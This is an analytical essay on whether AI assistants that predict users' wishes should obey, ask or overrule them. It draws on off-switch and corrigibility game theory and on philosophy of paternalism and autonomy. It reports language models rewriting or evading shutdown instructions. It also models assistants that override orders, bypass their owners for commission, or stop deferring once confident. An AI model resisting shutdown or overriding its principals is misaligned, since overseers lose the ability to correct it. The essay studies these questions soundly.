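
### The wish to decide

Defenders of the assistant reply that if deciding matters to people, then they want to decide, and a perfect assistant would foresee that wish like any other. It would order the soap, leave the letter alone, and mention the job advertisement without applying.

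This reply works for much of life. Merely knowing what someone will choose doesn't take the choice away. After thirty years of marriage, a woman may know that her husband will order the fish, but he still orders it himself. Any harm to his freedom would come from her acting on that prediction before he orders.

But the assistant can satisfy its owner's wish to decide only by letting her decide, and then it no longer meets every wish before she expresses it. This defence of the assistant therefore gives up the feature that people objected to. Asking her about an order it had already placed wouldn't satisfy the wish either, because she would get only the experience of deciding, which is roughly what people get in Nozick's experience machine.

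The reply also leaves open who settles which decisions are hers. If the assistant predicts this too, it controls the division of labour between them. It may foresee that she wants to settle the division herself, but then it has still decided when to ask her. Frankfurt noticed that desires about desires could pile up in the same way, and thought that a person ends the series by committing herself so decisively that no further question remains. An assistant cannot make that commitment for her, but she can make it with little effort. She might tell the assistant to buy whatever it chooses for the kitchen and to ask her about anything addressed to another person.

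The reply does not protect someone who has stopped wanting to decide anything. A perfect assistant would find no wish to decide in her and would take over everything, correctly by its own standard. She would be close to the wanton, who, Frankfurt writes, lacks a free will "by default" because he has no preference about what moves him. People who think only satisfied wishes matter will say she has lost nothing, while Raz would say she is no longer an author of her life. Neither side can settle the dispute by appealing to her wishes, because they disagree about whether anything else matters. It would help to know how she stopped caring and whether the assistant contributed.

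### What a person can hand over

A person can stay free while a machine meets a great many of her wishes before she expresses them, but not if it meets all of them. A perfect assistant can take over a decision without loss if she is not divided about it, cares only about the result, has knowingly handed it over, and isn't making a promise to anyone by it. Buying bin bags easily meets these conditions, and so does claiming a refund on an overpriced television. For most people, choosing coffee does too, but not for the woman torn between decaf and ordinary coffee, because she is still working out which she wants to want.

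The answer is less clear for books and holidays. Someone who enjoys browsing loses a small pleasure if the right novel arrives unasked, and she may learn less about her own taste. Sunstein concedes that personalised defaults do not promote learning and that active choosing is better for it. These are real losses, but a person can reasonably accept them, and 41% of his respondents said they would.

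He has also proposed sorting purchases by how much effort they take and how much people enjoy making them. That works well for shopping, where the tedious, slow purchases are the obvious ones to hand over. It would be a bad rule for an assistant that also handles messages, because writing to a grieving friend is difficult and no fun, which would make it a strong candidate for automation.

A person loses something if she lets an assistant decide whether she should give up smoking, accept a job, forgive a brother or promise to be at a wedding, even if it would get every decision right. Some of these decisions settle what she stands for, and others shape years of her life or commit her to people who will rely on her word. The assistant can still do a lot to help, such as finding the train times and setting out the terms of the job. It can even tell her that she will probably turn the job down,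 though she may then take it, partly because the prediction annoyed her.

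## Does a machine that knows what you want still have a reason to obey you?

Suppose an assistant tells its owner she will probably turn down a job, then waits for her answer, leaving the decision to her. It has an obvious reason to wait while it is unsure what she will say, but that reason is harder to find once it can predict her answers almost perfectly. Computer scientists have studied this problem with small mathematical games in which a machine scores points for whatever benefits its user. The machine has a reason to obey in these games if obeying gives it a higher expected score than its other options.

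### The off-switch game

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee once somebody turns it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a kind of goal that would give a machine an incentive to leave its off switch working.

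In their game, a machine is considering a single action, such as booking a hotel. It can act without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the machine off. The machine's goal is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. She knows, but she can't write her preferences down as a formula.

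Call the action's worth to her U, which is positive if the action makes her better off and negative if it makes her worse off. If nothing happens, the score is 0. Writing E for the average over everything the machine thinks possible, the three options are worth:

- Acting: E[U]
- Stopping: 0
- Asking a person who always decides correctly: E[max(U, 0)]

Asking and acting have the same result when the action is good, because she approves it. When the action is bad, asking avoids the loss. Asking therefore beats acting by the chance that the action is bad times the average loss if it is. Similarly, it beats stopping by the chance that the action is good times the average gain if it is. The machine's incentive to ask, Δ, is its lead over the better of the two alternatives, which is the smaller of these figures:

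Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) = min{P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]}

Neither figure can be negative. If the person always decides correctly, Δ ≥ 0, and Δ > 0 whenever the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad (Theorem 1). This holds even for a very confident machine, though the incentive shrinks as the machine becomes more certain.

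The incentive exists only because the person's refusal is evidence of whether the action is good. If lightning pressed the switch at random, the machine would do better to rely on its own estimate.

Corollary 1 covers a machine that is certain of U. Let q be the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, so that asking yields qU on average. This is (1 − q)U less than acting if U is positive, and q|U| less than stopping if U is negative. Asking is therefore optimal if and only if she always approves good actions and always blocks bad ones, and even then it only ties with the better of acting and stopping.

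### When the user makes mistakes

Suppose the household assistant could buy its owner a train ticket that is worth +10 to her if she wants it and −20 if she doesn't. If the assistant is 90% confident that she wants it, buying it without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 if she never errs, because she turns down any ticket she doesn't want. If she decides wrongly 5% of the time, asking is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 20 = 8.45.

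| Confidence that she wants it | Act alone | Ask a user who never errs | Ask a user who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.395 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

If the owner never errs, the gain from asking falls from 2 to 0.2 as the assistant's confidence rises from 90% to 99%, and to zero when it is certain. If she errs 5% of the time, the assistant still asks at 90% confidence but acts alone at 99%. It stops asking at about 97.4%, because beyond that point she would lose more by mistakenly refusing tickets she wants than she would save by refusing those she doesn't. Horvitz's rule for acting unasked took into account that questions bother people. This example assumes they don't, and the assistant stops asking because its own estimate is more reliable than her answer.

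Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out a general formula that allows for a user who judges good proposals more accurately than bad ones. Under this formula, if a user approves everything without reading it, asking her at 90% confidence is worth 9 − 2 = 7, the same as acting alone. She has no protection against unwanted tickets, but the assistant has no reason to bypass her, since only mistaken refusals would give it one.

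How much human error a machine should tolerate depends on the stakes. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example of Russell's in which an AI assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's worth to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% confident that she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If her answers mislead Rob more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. In the train example, also at 90% confidence, the owner could err up to 18% of the time before the assistant stopped asking. The threshold is lower for the hotel because Alice loses, on average, only 5 from an unwanted booking but 45 from missing a good one.

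Alice could mislead Rob without being foolish, for example if a bad line garbled her answer or she deceived herself about what she likes. Neth also distinguishes deferring to Alice from learning from her. Rob may have a reason to hear her answer, since information about her is useful, but it can then do the opposite of what she says. If she misleads it 2% of the time, Rob should book the hotel whichever answer it hears. So even when an assistant asks a question, the answer may not change what it does.

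Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that machines should sometimes ignore people. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. For adults, they assumed that mistakes are more common when little is at stake. If the machine's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they showed that:

Δ = σ² × (how steeply her chance of approving rises with U) − |μ| × (her chance of overturning the machine's best guess)

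The first term is large when the machine is unsure and her answers depend closely on what is good for her. The second term is what the machine would lose if her corrections were random.

Keeping a machine as unsure as possible to make it obey would make it less useful. In the researchers' simulations, a machine produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified. Adding doubt made it ask more and help less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

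Neth raises the more basic difficulty that if people sometimes mislead the machine, whether it defers to them depends on its starting beliefs. Giving it the right ones is presumably as hard as specifying what people want, a task the off-switch game seemed to spare engineers because the machine would defer anyway.

### Obedience over many orders

The off-switch game consists of one decision, but a household assistant gets orders for years. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a long series of orders. In each round, a person orders an action, and a robot either carries it out or does something else. Her preferences are fixed weights on features of the actions, such as the price and taste of groceries. She knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders, allowing that some may be mistakes.

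The researchers define the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order. They define its advantage as how much more value the person gets, on average, from what it does than from what she ordered. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero because it does what she ordered, so a robot must sometimes disobey to have a positive advantage.

According to their Theorem 3, the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never errs, every set of weights that fits all her orders makes the latest order the best action available, so the robot obeys even though it doesn't know which set is correct. If she errs occasionally, the robot's estimate approaches her true weights over many rounds, as long as it didn't rule them out at the start. It can then identify some of her orders as mistakes and do something better.

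This is also why the robot obeys less as it learns. At first, a surprising order is nearly all the evidence the robot has about what she wants, but after a thousand orders it is one piece among many. In the long run, the robot obeys only when she orders the best action, so if she does that 95% of the time, it obeys 95% of the time. In simulations, people who made more mistakes gained more from the robot in the end, but it took longer to learn from them because their orders were less informative. A grocery assistant that worked this way might buy the fennel its owner asks for in January, but by December it might treat the same request as a mistake and send celery instead.

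She benefits from the celery only if the assistant's model of her is right. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models lacked some of the features the person cared about. These robots obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that followed every order. Suppose the assistant's model covers only price, taste and delivery time, and its owner orders expensive, mediocre coffee that will take a week to arrive, because a friend is struggling to keep the shop open. No sensible weighting of the three features would favor this order, and the assistant has no way to represent her reason for it, so it will treat the order as a mistake and override her.

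Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. Robots with too many features obeyed more than they needed to but were still more useful than blindly obedient ones. The researchers therefore recommend giving a robot's model too many features rather than too few. They also propose a test for missing features. The robot first obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation, and calculates how often it would have followed an order if that order had been its only evidence. With a simple enough method of estimation, a robot with a sound model should nearly always have followed the order. If it would often have disobeyed, it should keep obeying after the trial.

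Because these robots treat preferences as fixed, they would also handle a change of mind badly. If someone becomes a vegetarian after buying bacon for five years, her robot would count all those purchases as evidence that her first vegetarian order is a mistake. The longer its record of her buying bacon, the longer it would take to treat vegetarian food as what she wants.

People can also look unreliable without making any mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone who can't rank her options, and so may choose one today and the other tomorrow. It proves that a machine that assumes she can always rank them will regard her as irrational. The woman torn between decaf and ordinary coffee has a better claim than most people to make the choice herself, because she is undecided. But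 such a machine would treat her indecision as noise, and so would have less reason to consult her.

### A machine that is confidently wrong

People most need to be able to correct a machine when it is confident but wrong. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that even a moderately confident machine can be impossible to correct. In its example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, the shape the person wants needs a block at the side, while the next block for the other shape could go equally well at the side or on top.

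If she puts a block at the side, the robot calculates that she was certain to do this if she wanted the first shape and had a 50% chance of doing it if she wanted the second. Her move therefore doubles the odds in favour of the right shape. But if the robot had given the wrong shape a probability of more than two-thirds, doubling the odds isn't enough, and it completes the wrong one. A block on top would only confirm its error, so she has no move that would get her the shape she wants.

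The robot goes wrong by interpreting her moves as if she were building alone. The researchers fix this by having it assume that she chooses her moves partly to tell it something. The robot can then identify her goal from a block at the side, whatever it believed before. They proved that this works in tasks where the person and the robot can each work out which move should signal which goal. With a household assistant, the owner can more easily just say what she wants. But if the assistant gives her words no more weight than her other behaviour, a long enough purchase history could still outweigh them.

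A machine may also be too sure of itself because of how it stores what it has learned. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a simulated machine that learned a user's tastes from 30 imperfect choices, then either acted, did nothing or asked her. In 1,000 runs, a machine that kept only a single best estimate of her tastes never asked. To have a reason to ask an imperfect user, it also needed to track how wrong that estimate might be. The paper also proves that if asking has any downside, a machine with no doubt should never ask, even if the user never errs. Without that downside, asking such a user would be exactly as good as deciding alone (Corollary 1).

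### Facts that only one of them knows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a machine that knew exactly what its user valued might still need an off switch, because the user may know facts about the world that the machine lacks. Without those facts, it could choose something that she knows to be disastrous. An assistant might know how much its owner enjoys Lisbon and book her a flight there, unaware that her sister is due to have a baby that day. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes a related point about proactive assistants, distinguishing a person's preferences from her present condition. Someone who loves dinner parties may be too ill this week to want help planning one.

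This gives even a machine with perfect knowledge of someone's preferences a reason to obey her. But the machine may also know things that she doesn't, which gives it a reason to act alone. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, built both possibilities into one game. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only her assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is meant for the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

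| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which yields an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which yields an average of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So the best assistant acts without asking half the time, even though it knows what she wants and she never makes an irrational choice.

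Giving the user more information can make the assistant defer to her less. In a variation with three versions of the system, the assistant always asks her when she can see only the first digit of the version number. It asks less often when she can see the whole number, because the two of them can then divide the decisions better.

Garber and colleagues also proved two results about an assistant and a user who can communicate without penalty. If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, they lose nothing by leaving every decision to her. The same is true of leaving every decision to the assistant if she can tell it everything she has observed. A product that reads its owner's calendar, messages and location brings her closer to the second arrangement. Its makers could instead put their effort into explaining to her what it has found, which would bring her closer to the first.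 The game's scoring favors neither arrangement in itself, because the score depends only on what happens, not on who decides. The researchers warn that such a score may leave out some of what a person cares about.

### Adding a value for deciding

In all these games, the machine consults the person only because her answer is useful evidence, and her answer becomes less useful once the machine has better evidence. Employers would probably not call a butler obedient if he followed orders only until he thought he knew better.

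Suppose deciding for herself is worth something to the owner, say 0.5 in the train example. If the assistant is 99% confident and she errs 5% of the time, asking is now worth 9.895, more than the 9.7 it gets by acting alone. If it is certain and she never errs, asking is better by 0.5, where before the two options were equal. This reason to ask remains however much the assistant learns. But somebody has to set the figure, and it should vary between decisions. It may be negative for bin bags, but for a letter to a grieving friend it could outweigh everything else. If the assistant estimates the figure from her behaviour, it may mistake her habit of accepting its choices for a lack of interest in choosing.

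The games also assume that the machine pursues only its owner's good. Suppose the assistant's score includes a commission of 11 for every ticket it buys. If it is 90% confident that its owner wants a ticket, and she errs 5% of the time when asked, buying without asking now scores 18 and asking scores 17.91. Without the commission, the assistant would have asked her. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to this assistant, because it no longer shares her goal.

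It is also unclear how far these results apply to existing assistants. As Neth acknowledges, nothing in the design of language models obviously corresponds to maximising an expected score. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned language models from 2025 that they would be shut down when they began their next task. Some of the models rewrote or evaded the shutdown instruction so that they could finish. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to take precedence over what the user says.

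Some researchers would therefore make obedience a goal in its own right, so that it doesn't depend on the machine's doubts. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a machine five separate goals. Deferring to people ranks first and being useful ranks last, with weights set so that no gain in usefulness can make up for a failure to defer. At 99% confidence, such an assistant would ask its fallible owner about the train ticket, at an expected loss of 0.305. In the single-decision version it waits for approval whenever it can, which is more deference than most people want for routine purchases such as bin bags. Benavoli and colleagues propose a narrower rule that gives absolute priority only to an instruction to shut down. An assistant with this rule might still send celery when its owner asked for fennel, but no benefit from the shopping could justify continuing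 after she told it to shut down.

Nayebi proved that a machine can accept every correction and still make its user worse off on average, and that one that refuses correction can make her better off. The proof that the five goals benefit the user assumes that she always switches the machine off when she expects its action to be worse than nothing, so it doesn't cover someone who approves everything without reading it. This is one reason to leave machines some room to refuse. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that letting machines disobey is meaningless unless they can give considered reasons, and that people can override some of their refusals but not all.

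## May a computer overrule what people say they want?

In the obedience games, a machine that judges better than its user can have a reason to overrule her. That doesn't make it right to do so, because she may be entitled to decide badly. The household assistant could face this problem in three cases:

- A woman on a diet orders a chocolate cake.
- A man asked the assistant last week to keep him from gambling. Tonight he asks it to let him into a betting site.
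- A woman tells the assistant to turn down a hospital treatment, and it predicts that she would later be glad to have had it.

Each time, the assistant could override a stated wish in the name of another, and it might well be right about that other wish.

### Mill's two arguments

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". But he also wanted people to make much more effort to promote the good of others. An assistant that followed Mill could therefore warn the dieter and even argue with her, as long as it then ordered the cake. Some people would dislike even the arguing. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence its users, often because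 they wanted to make their own decisions.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, an essay from the early 1970s, found two arguments in Mill. One is that interference usually does more harm than good, because people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders, who rely on general assumptions that may not fit the case. This argument gets weaker as prediction improves. A computer assistant with five years of someone's orders and messages has a good deal of information about her in particular, and may sometimes predict her regrets better than she can.

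Mill's other argument is that choosing is valuable in itself, however foolish the choice. He thought a person's own way of arranging his life was best because it was his own. Better prediction does not affect this argument, so it matters most for a computer that anticipates wishes well. But Dworkin thought even this argument allows some interference. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would lose the power to make later choices. Dworkin drew from this the narrow principle that interference can be justified if it preserves a wider range of freedom for the same person.

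The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, also by Dworkin, defines acting paternalistically as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because you believe it will benefit them. It can be hard to tell whether an assistant meets the first condition. If it refuses to order a cake, its owner can walk to the bakery, so it has withheld a service without limiting her liberty. If it also controls her bank card and the front door, the refusal is closer to a ban. If an assistant run by a shop hides the cake to sell her a more expensive pudding, that isn't paternalism, because the shop isn't doing it for her good.

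### A wrong fact or a different aim

It matters why the dieter ordered the cake. She may wrongly think it is sugar-free, so the cake is a bad way of getting what she wants. Or she may know what is in it and have decided that her daughter's birthday matters more than her diet. The assistant could correct the mistake about sugar without changing her aims, but it could overrule her decision about the birthday only by replacing her aim with its own.

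The encyclopedia entry calls people "weak" paternalists if they would interfere only with mistakes about means, and "strong" paternalists if they would also interfere with mistaken ends. A weak paternalist would stop a man who tried to jump out of a window because he believed he would float to the ground, but not one who tried to jump because he thought it was important to be spontaneous.

Even a mistake of fact rarely justifies more than a delay. In Mill's example, someone is about to cross a damaged bridge. If we can't warn him, perhaps because we don't speak his language, we may hold him back until we find out whether he knows about the danger. An assistant that speaks its owner's language seldom has this excuse. It can show her the sugar content and ask whether she still wants the cake. If she doesn't reply, it might hold the order for an hour, but once she replies it has no more reason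 to wait.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) reaches a similar view from a more protective starting point. It proposes that AI assistants should owe their users the duties of a fiduciary, who must put a client's interests first. It considers a user who asks for tips on the best vape, and concludes that a fiduciary should advise the user and respect their choice, not act as a moral authority.

Some cases are not clearly about either facts or aims. Dworkin imagined a driver who knows the accident statistics but insists that the bother of fastening a seat belt outweighs them. He suspected that this driver's values were inconsistent somewhere. He also admitted that he often left his own belt undone. He had done roughly the same calculation as everyone else but ignored the answer. Overruling someone like Dworkin is easier to defend, because nobody has to impose a new aim on him. But the two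 drivers look the same to an observer, as do a dieter who has changed her priorities and one who has given in to temptation.

### What people do and what they say on reflection

A guest at a party may finish a bowl of potato chips while hoping that the host won't refill it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to explain how a website whose owners sincerely want to please people can make them worse off. In their model, each person has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, the person goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to leave. The thoughtful self also decides whether to visit the site at all.

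Suppose a woman wants to watch ten videos per visit on average. Each gives her 0.2 more than she would get from doing something else, but any video she watches after she has had enough gives her nothing and costs her 1 in lost time. If each video has a probability p of grabbing her impulsive self, she watches p/(1 − p) videos too many on average. With these invented numbers, the model gives:

| Chance that a video grabs her | Average videos per visit | Her gain from a visit |
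|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 50% | 11 | 1 |
| 60% | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 13 | −1 |

As the videos become more gripping, her visits get longer, and a company that measures only time will think she is happier. Its figures rise steadily until p passes two-thirds. Beyond that point, a visit does her more harm than good, so her thoughtful self stops going and she deletes her account.

Kleinberg and colleagues chose to treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, so their model is not evidence that the thoughtful self is right. They don't think every impulse is bad for people. A host can safely refill a bowl of salad, and shouldn't ban chips just because guests eat more of them than they would like.

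*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Twitter with 806 American users. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking algorithm, which predicted what people would engage with, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the tweets together and asked whether the user wanted to see more like each one.

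Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the tweets in the plain feed (a standard deviation measures how much ratings vary). They rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the plain feed's political tweets. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The differences in ratings are small, but they suggest that time spent is a poor guide to what people say they value.

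The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets each person had said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Giving people what they say they want can therefore have its own faults, although this feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of which came from the algorithm.

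Twitter's algorithm relied on people's behaviour and mostly ignored what they would have said they wanted. The evidence is therefore a better reason to ask people what they want than to overrule their answers on the grounds that they don't know. It doesn't settle the case of the dieter who orders cake, because her order is a statement as well as a piece of behaviour, so her assistant has two statements from her, one about her diet and one about tonight.

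### When an earlier wish can bind a later one

The man who gambles has also made two statements, but in the first he told the assistant what to do about the second. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast before they pass the Sirens, and to ignore him if he asks them to let him go. Dworkin thought the crew would be entitled to keep him tied up even if he claimed to have changed his mind, because he had wanted to guard against exactly that change. People now call this a Ulysses contract, after Odysseus's Roman name. It gives the assistant a good reason to keep the betting site closed tonight. The assistant would still be overriding what the man says tonight, but it would be enforcing a wish he stated himself, not its guess at what he would want.

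The permission is narrow, though. Odysseus chose the restraint himself, while calm, to protect himself from a particular danger, and it ended once the ship had passed the island. If the man had only remarked at breakfast that he gambles too much, he would not have asked the assistant to stop him. If he wants to get into the site to withdraw the £300 left in his account, the assistant can help him recover the money without letting him bet, because this isn't the request he was afraid of making. And if he asked for the block in a panic after losing his rent, he may not have been thinking more clearly then than he is now.

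How long the block lasts matters too. Mill distrusted irrevocable decisions about the distant future, because people make them before they have the experience that might change their minds. By that reasoning, a lifelong block is harder to defend than one for a month. A reasonable compromise would be for the assistant to lift the block three days after the man asks. Tonight's urge will probably have gone by then, but if he has changed his mind after careful thought, he should still want the block lifted. Dworkin suggested a similar "cooling off" period for some irreversible decisions.

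An assistant can't give itself this permission by predicting that the man would have asked for a block if he had thought of it. A crew that tied up its captain because they predicted he would have ordered it would be committing mutiny, even if they understood him well.

People may be reluctant to bind themselves even when they can. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote standing rules for AI agents. They chose "ask" for most of the rules, which left the decisions for later, and then approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. The study concludes that permission is partly "a commitment-design problem". A rule that tells the assistant to ask first is almost useless to the gambler, because the assistant will ask him when he most wants to say yes.

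The dieter has a plan, and people usually keep the right to make exceptions to their plans. Unless she has made a Ulysses contract by asking the assistant to refuse her cake, it can remind her of the diet once and then place the order.

### Glad afterwards

The woman who refuses treatment hasn't asked anyone to restrain her, either. The case for overriding her depends on consent she hasn't given yet. Dworkin used the term "future-oriented consent" for something similar in families, where parents restrict a child and bet that the child will later see that they were right.

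Suppose nine out of ten patients surveyed two years after the treatment say they are glad they had it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because patients who died can't answer the survey. People also come to terms with what happens to them. If a patient would be just as content two years after refusing the treatment, her later contentment would be no reason to prefer it. To make a fair prediction, the computer would have to compare her likely future with the treatment to her likely future without it.

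Even if the assistant did this perfectly, she might have a good reason to refuse, such as wanting to spend the summer with her grandchildren instead of in a hospital. If she thinks the treatment takes six months when it takes six weeks, the assistant should correct her. It should also tell her that she would probably be glad afterwards that she had the treatment. But the assistant knows no better than she does whether her opinion in two years should count for more than her opinion today. Dworkin gave the example of a Christian Scientist for whom refusing a blood transfusion may matter more than staying alive. He acknowledged that we are more reluctant to accept interference when the disagreement is about values.

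Dworkin proposed two limits on paternalistic laws, and the second is much more useful for a computer. The first was that the authorities should bear a heavy burden of proof. He wrote, "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". Taken literally, this counts an unjust interference as at least twice as bad as a ruined life, so an official would have to be more than two-thirds sure before stepping in. An accurate assistant would often be that sure. The second was that the authorities must use any less restrictive alternative that would achieve the same end, even at great expense. An assistant nearly always has an alternative to try, because it can tell its owner what it expects and ask her again. If she still refuses, it has no good reason to accept the hospital appointment behind her back.

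This changes if she becomes too ill to express a wish. The assistant has no current refusal to override, and a good prediction may be the best guide anyone has. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explored AI agents that could represent people in this situation. One participant preferred to give authority to the agent rather than to doctors, because the law might compel them to resuscitate her. Another couldn't decide whether her agent should stick to a fixed directive or change as she did. An agent that changes with her could represent her better at sixty, but it could also slowly replace what she had said with what it predicted.

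### Speaking for the "real" self

A defender of the override might say that it doesn't really go against the woman, because it serves the person she would be if she were calm and well informed. Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), the text of a 1958 lecture, famously warns against this kind of argument.

Berlin began with the ordinary wish to be one's own master. Someone who controls her impulses can seem to have two selves, a higher one that rules and a lower one that obeys. Other people may then claim to know what her higher self wants. If they believe this, they can ignore or even torture the actual person on behalf of that "real" self, and insist that she is free because she is getting what she truly chose.

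Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good can sometimes be right, but he objected to the claim that they had chosen it themselves. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a person would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses.

An assistant that cancels the dieter's cake could tell her, "I didn't order the cake because I think you'd regret it." She would then know it had overruled her and could object. If it said "Your basket now matches your goals" instead, it would attribute to her a decision she never made. If the company recorded the cancellation as a wish granted, its figures would overstate how often the assistant does what people ask.

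Rulers have often simply asserted what their subjects' real selves wanted, but a computer can infer it from years of records. Its conclusions may be more accurate, but also harder to argue with. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers people's motives from their behaviour, warns that AI often uses authoritative language that hides subjective judgements.

Asking people to approve the inferred self is a weaker check than it seems. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people who had helped to personalise an agent accepted its views as their own, despite clear differences in how they and the agent expressed them. The agent's training data and its developers' decisions had also shaped those views. The company may have its own interests too. Whether an assistant inferred that a customer really wanted to diet or to eat cake would probably depend on whether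 it belonged to a health insurer or a bakery.

Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* partly defends appeals to an ideal self. It distinguishes paternalism that judges someone by her own standards, including those of her "true" or "ideal" self, from paternalism that uses a standard wholly outside her point of view. Overruling the dieter because of her own hopes seems less insulting than overruling her because of a stranger's opinion about what she should eat. But the danger Berlin described is also greatest when we appeal to her ideal self, because we can then pretend that she chose the standard, which we could not do if we openly applied an outside one.

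### Acting on what people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) sets out the most ambitious plan for a machine that acts on idealised wishes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, proposed it as a goal for a superintelligence acting on behalf of all humanity, not as a goal for a household product.

Yudkowsky started with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked but wouldn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky called box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". On a larger scale, the machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had matured further together. It would act only where those wishes agreed.

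Yudkowsky classified such wishes by their distance from the actual person. A wish is at a short distance if Fred would readily agree with it once somebody explained it, at a medium distance if he would need a long education first, and at a long distance if he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thought that people helping a friend shouldn't go beyond the short distance, because people are bad at predicting and too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". This would also be a good rule for a grocery assistant, but Yudkowsky didn't apply it to a machine that could grant any wish. He thought that giving Fred a genie that would carry out a fatal wish, after Fred had told it to stop warning him, would be morally close to shooting Fred.

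He knew that a machine with this much power could end up like Williamson's humanoids, and he mentioned that story as a future to avoid. His plan included several safeguards:

- The machine would need much more agreement to push people towards a particular future than to stop something they would regret.
- If people's extrapolated wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, it would ask for help or shut down safely instead of guessing.
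- If those wishes were against the whole arrangement, it would replace itself with something else or switch itself off.
- Before the final launch, a "Last Judge" might look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could stop the machine, but they couldn't steer it.

Critics worried that a majority could override minorities. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of people remained selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He still refused to add a list of rights, because he expected that if he wrote down ten, at least three would be wrong.

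*Time to Think about ASI Constitutions* objects that the proposal makes strong assumptions about how far people's wishes would converge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, replies that the machine should leave alone whatever people don't agree about. If it found that nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction but that people disagree about pizza toppings, it should prevent extinction and let them choose their own pizza.

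The Last Judge also creates a problem. Arbital suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built such a machine and looked at its plans, they might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and tried to change the result. But they might have missed a fatal error by refusing to look.

Berlin's warning applies to part of the plan. Yudkowsky denied that the machine would have any moral authority, and said he would have no duty to change his mind if he disagreed with it. This position avoids claiming that people have already chosen whatever the machine does. But he also guessed that the machine would harm people by arguing with them or showing them its reasoning. Anyone it overruled would therefore have little chance to point out a mistake.

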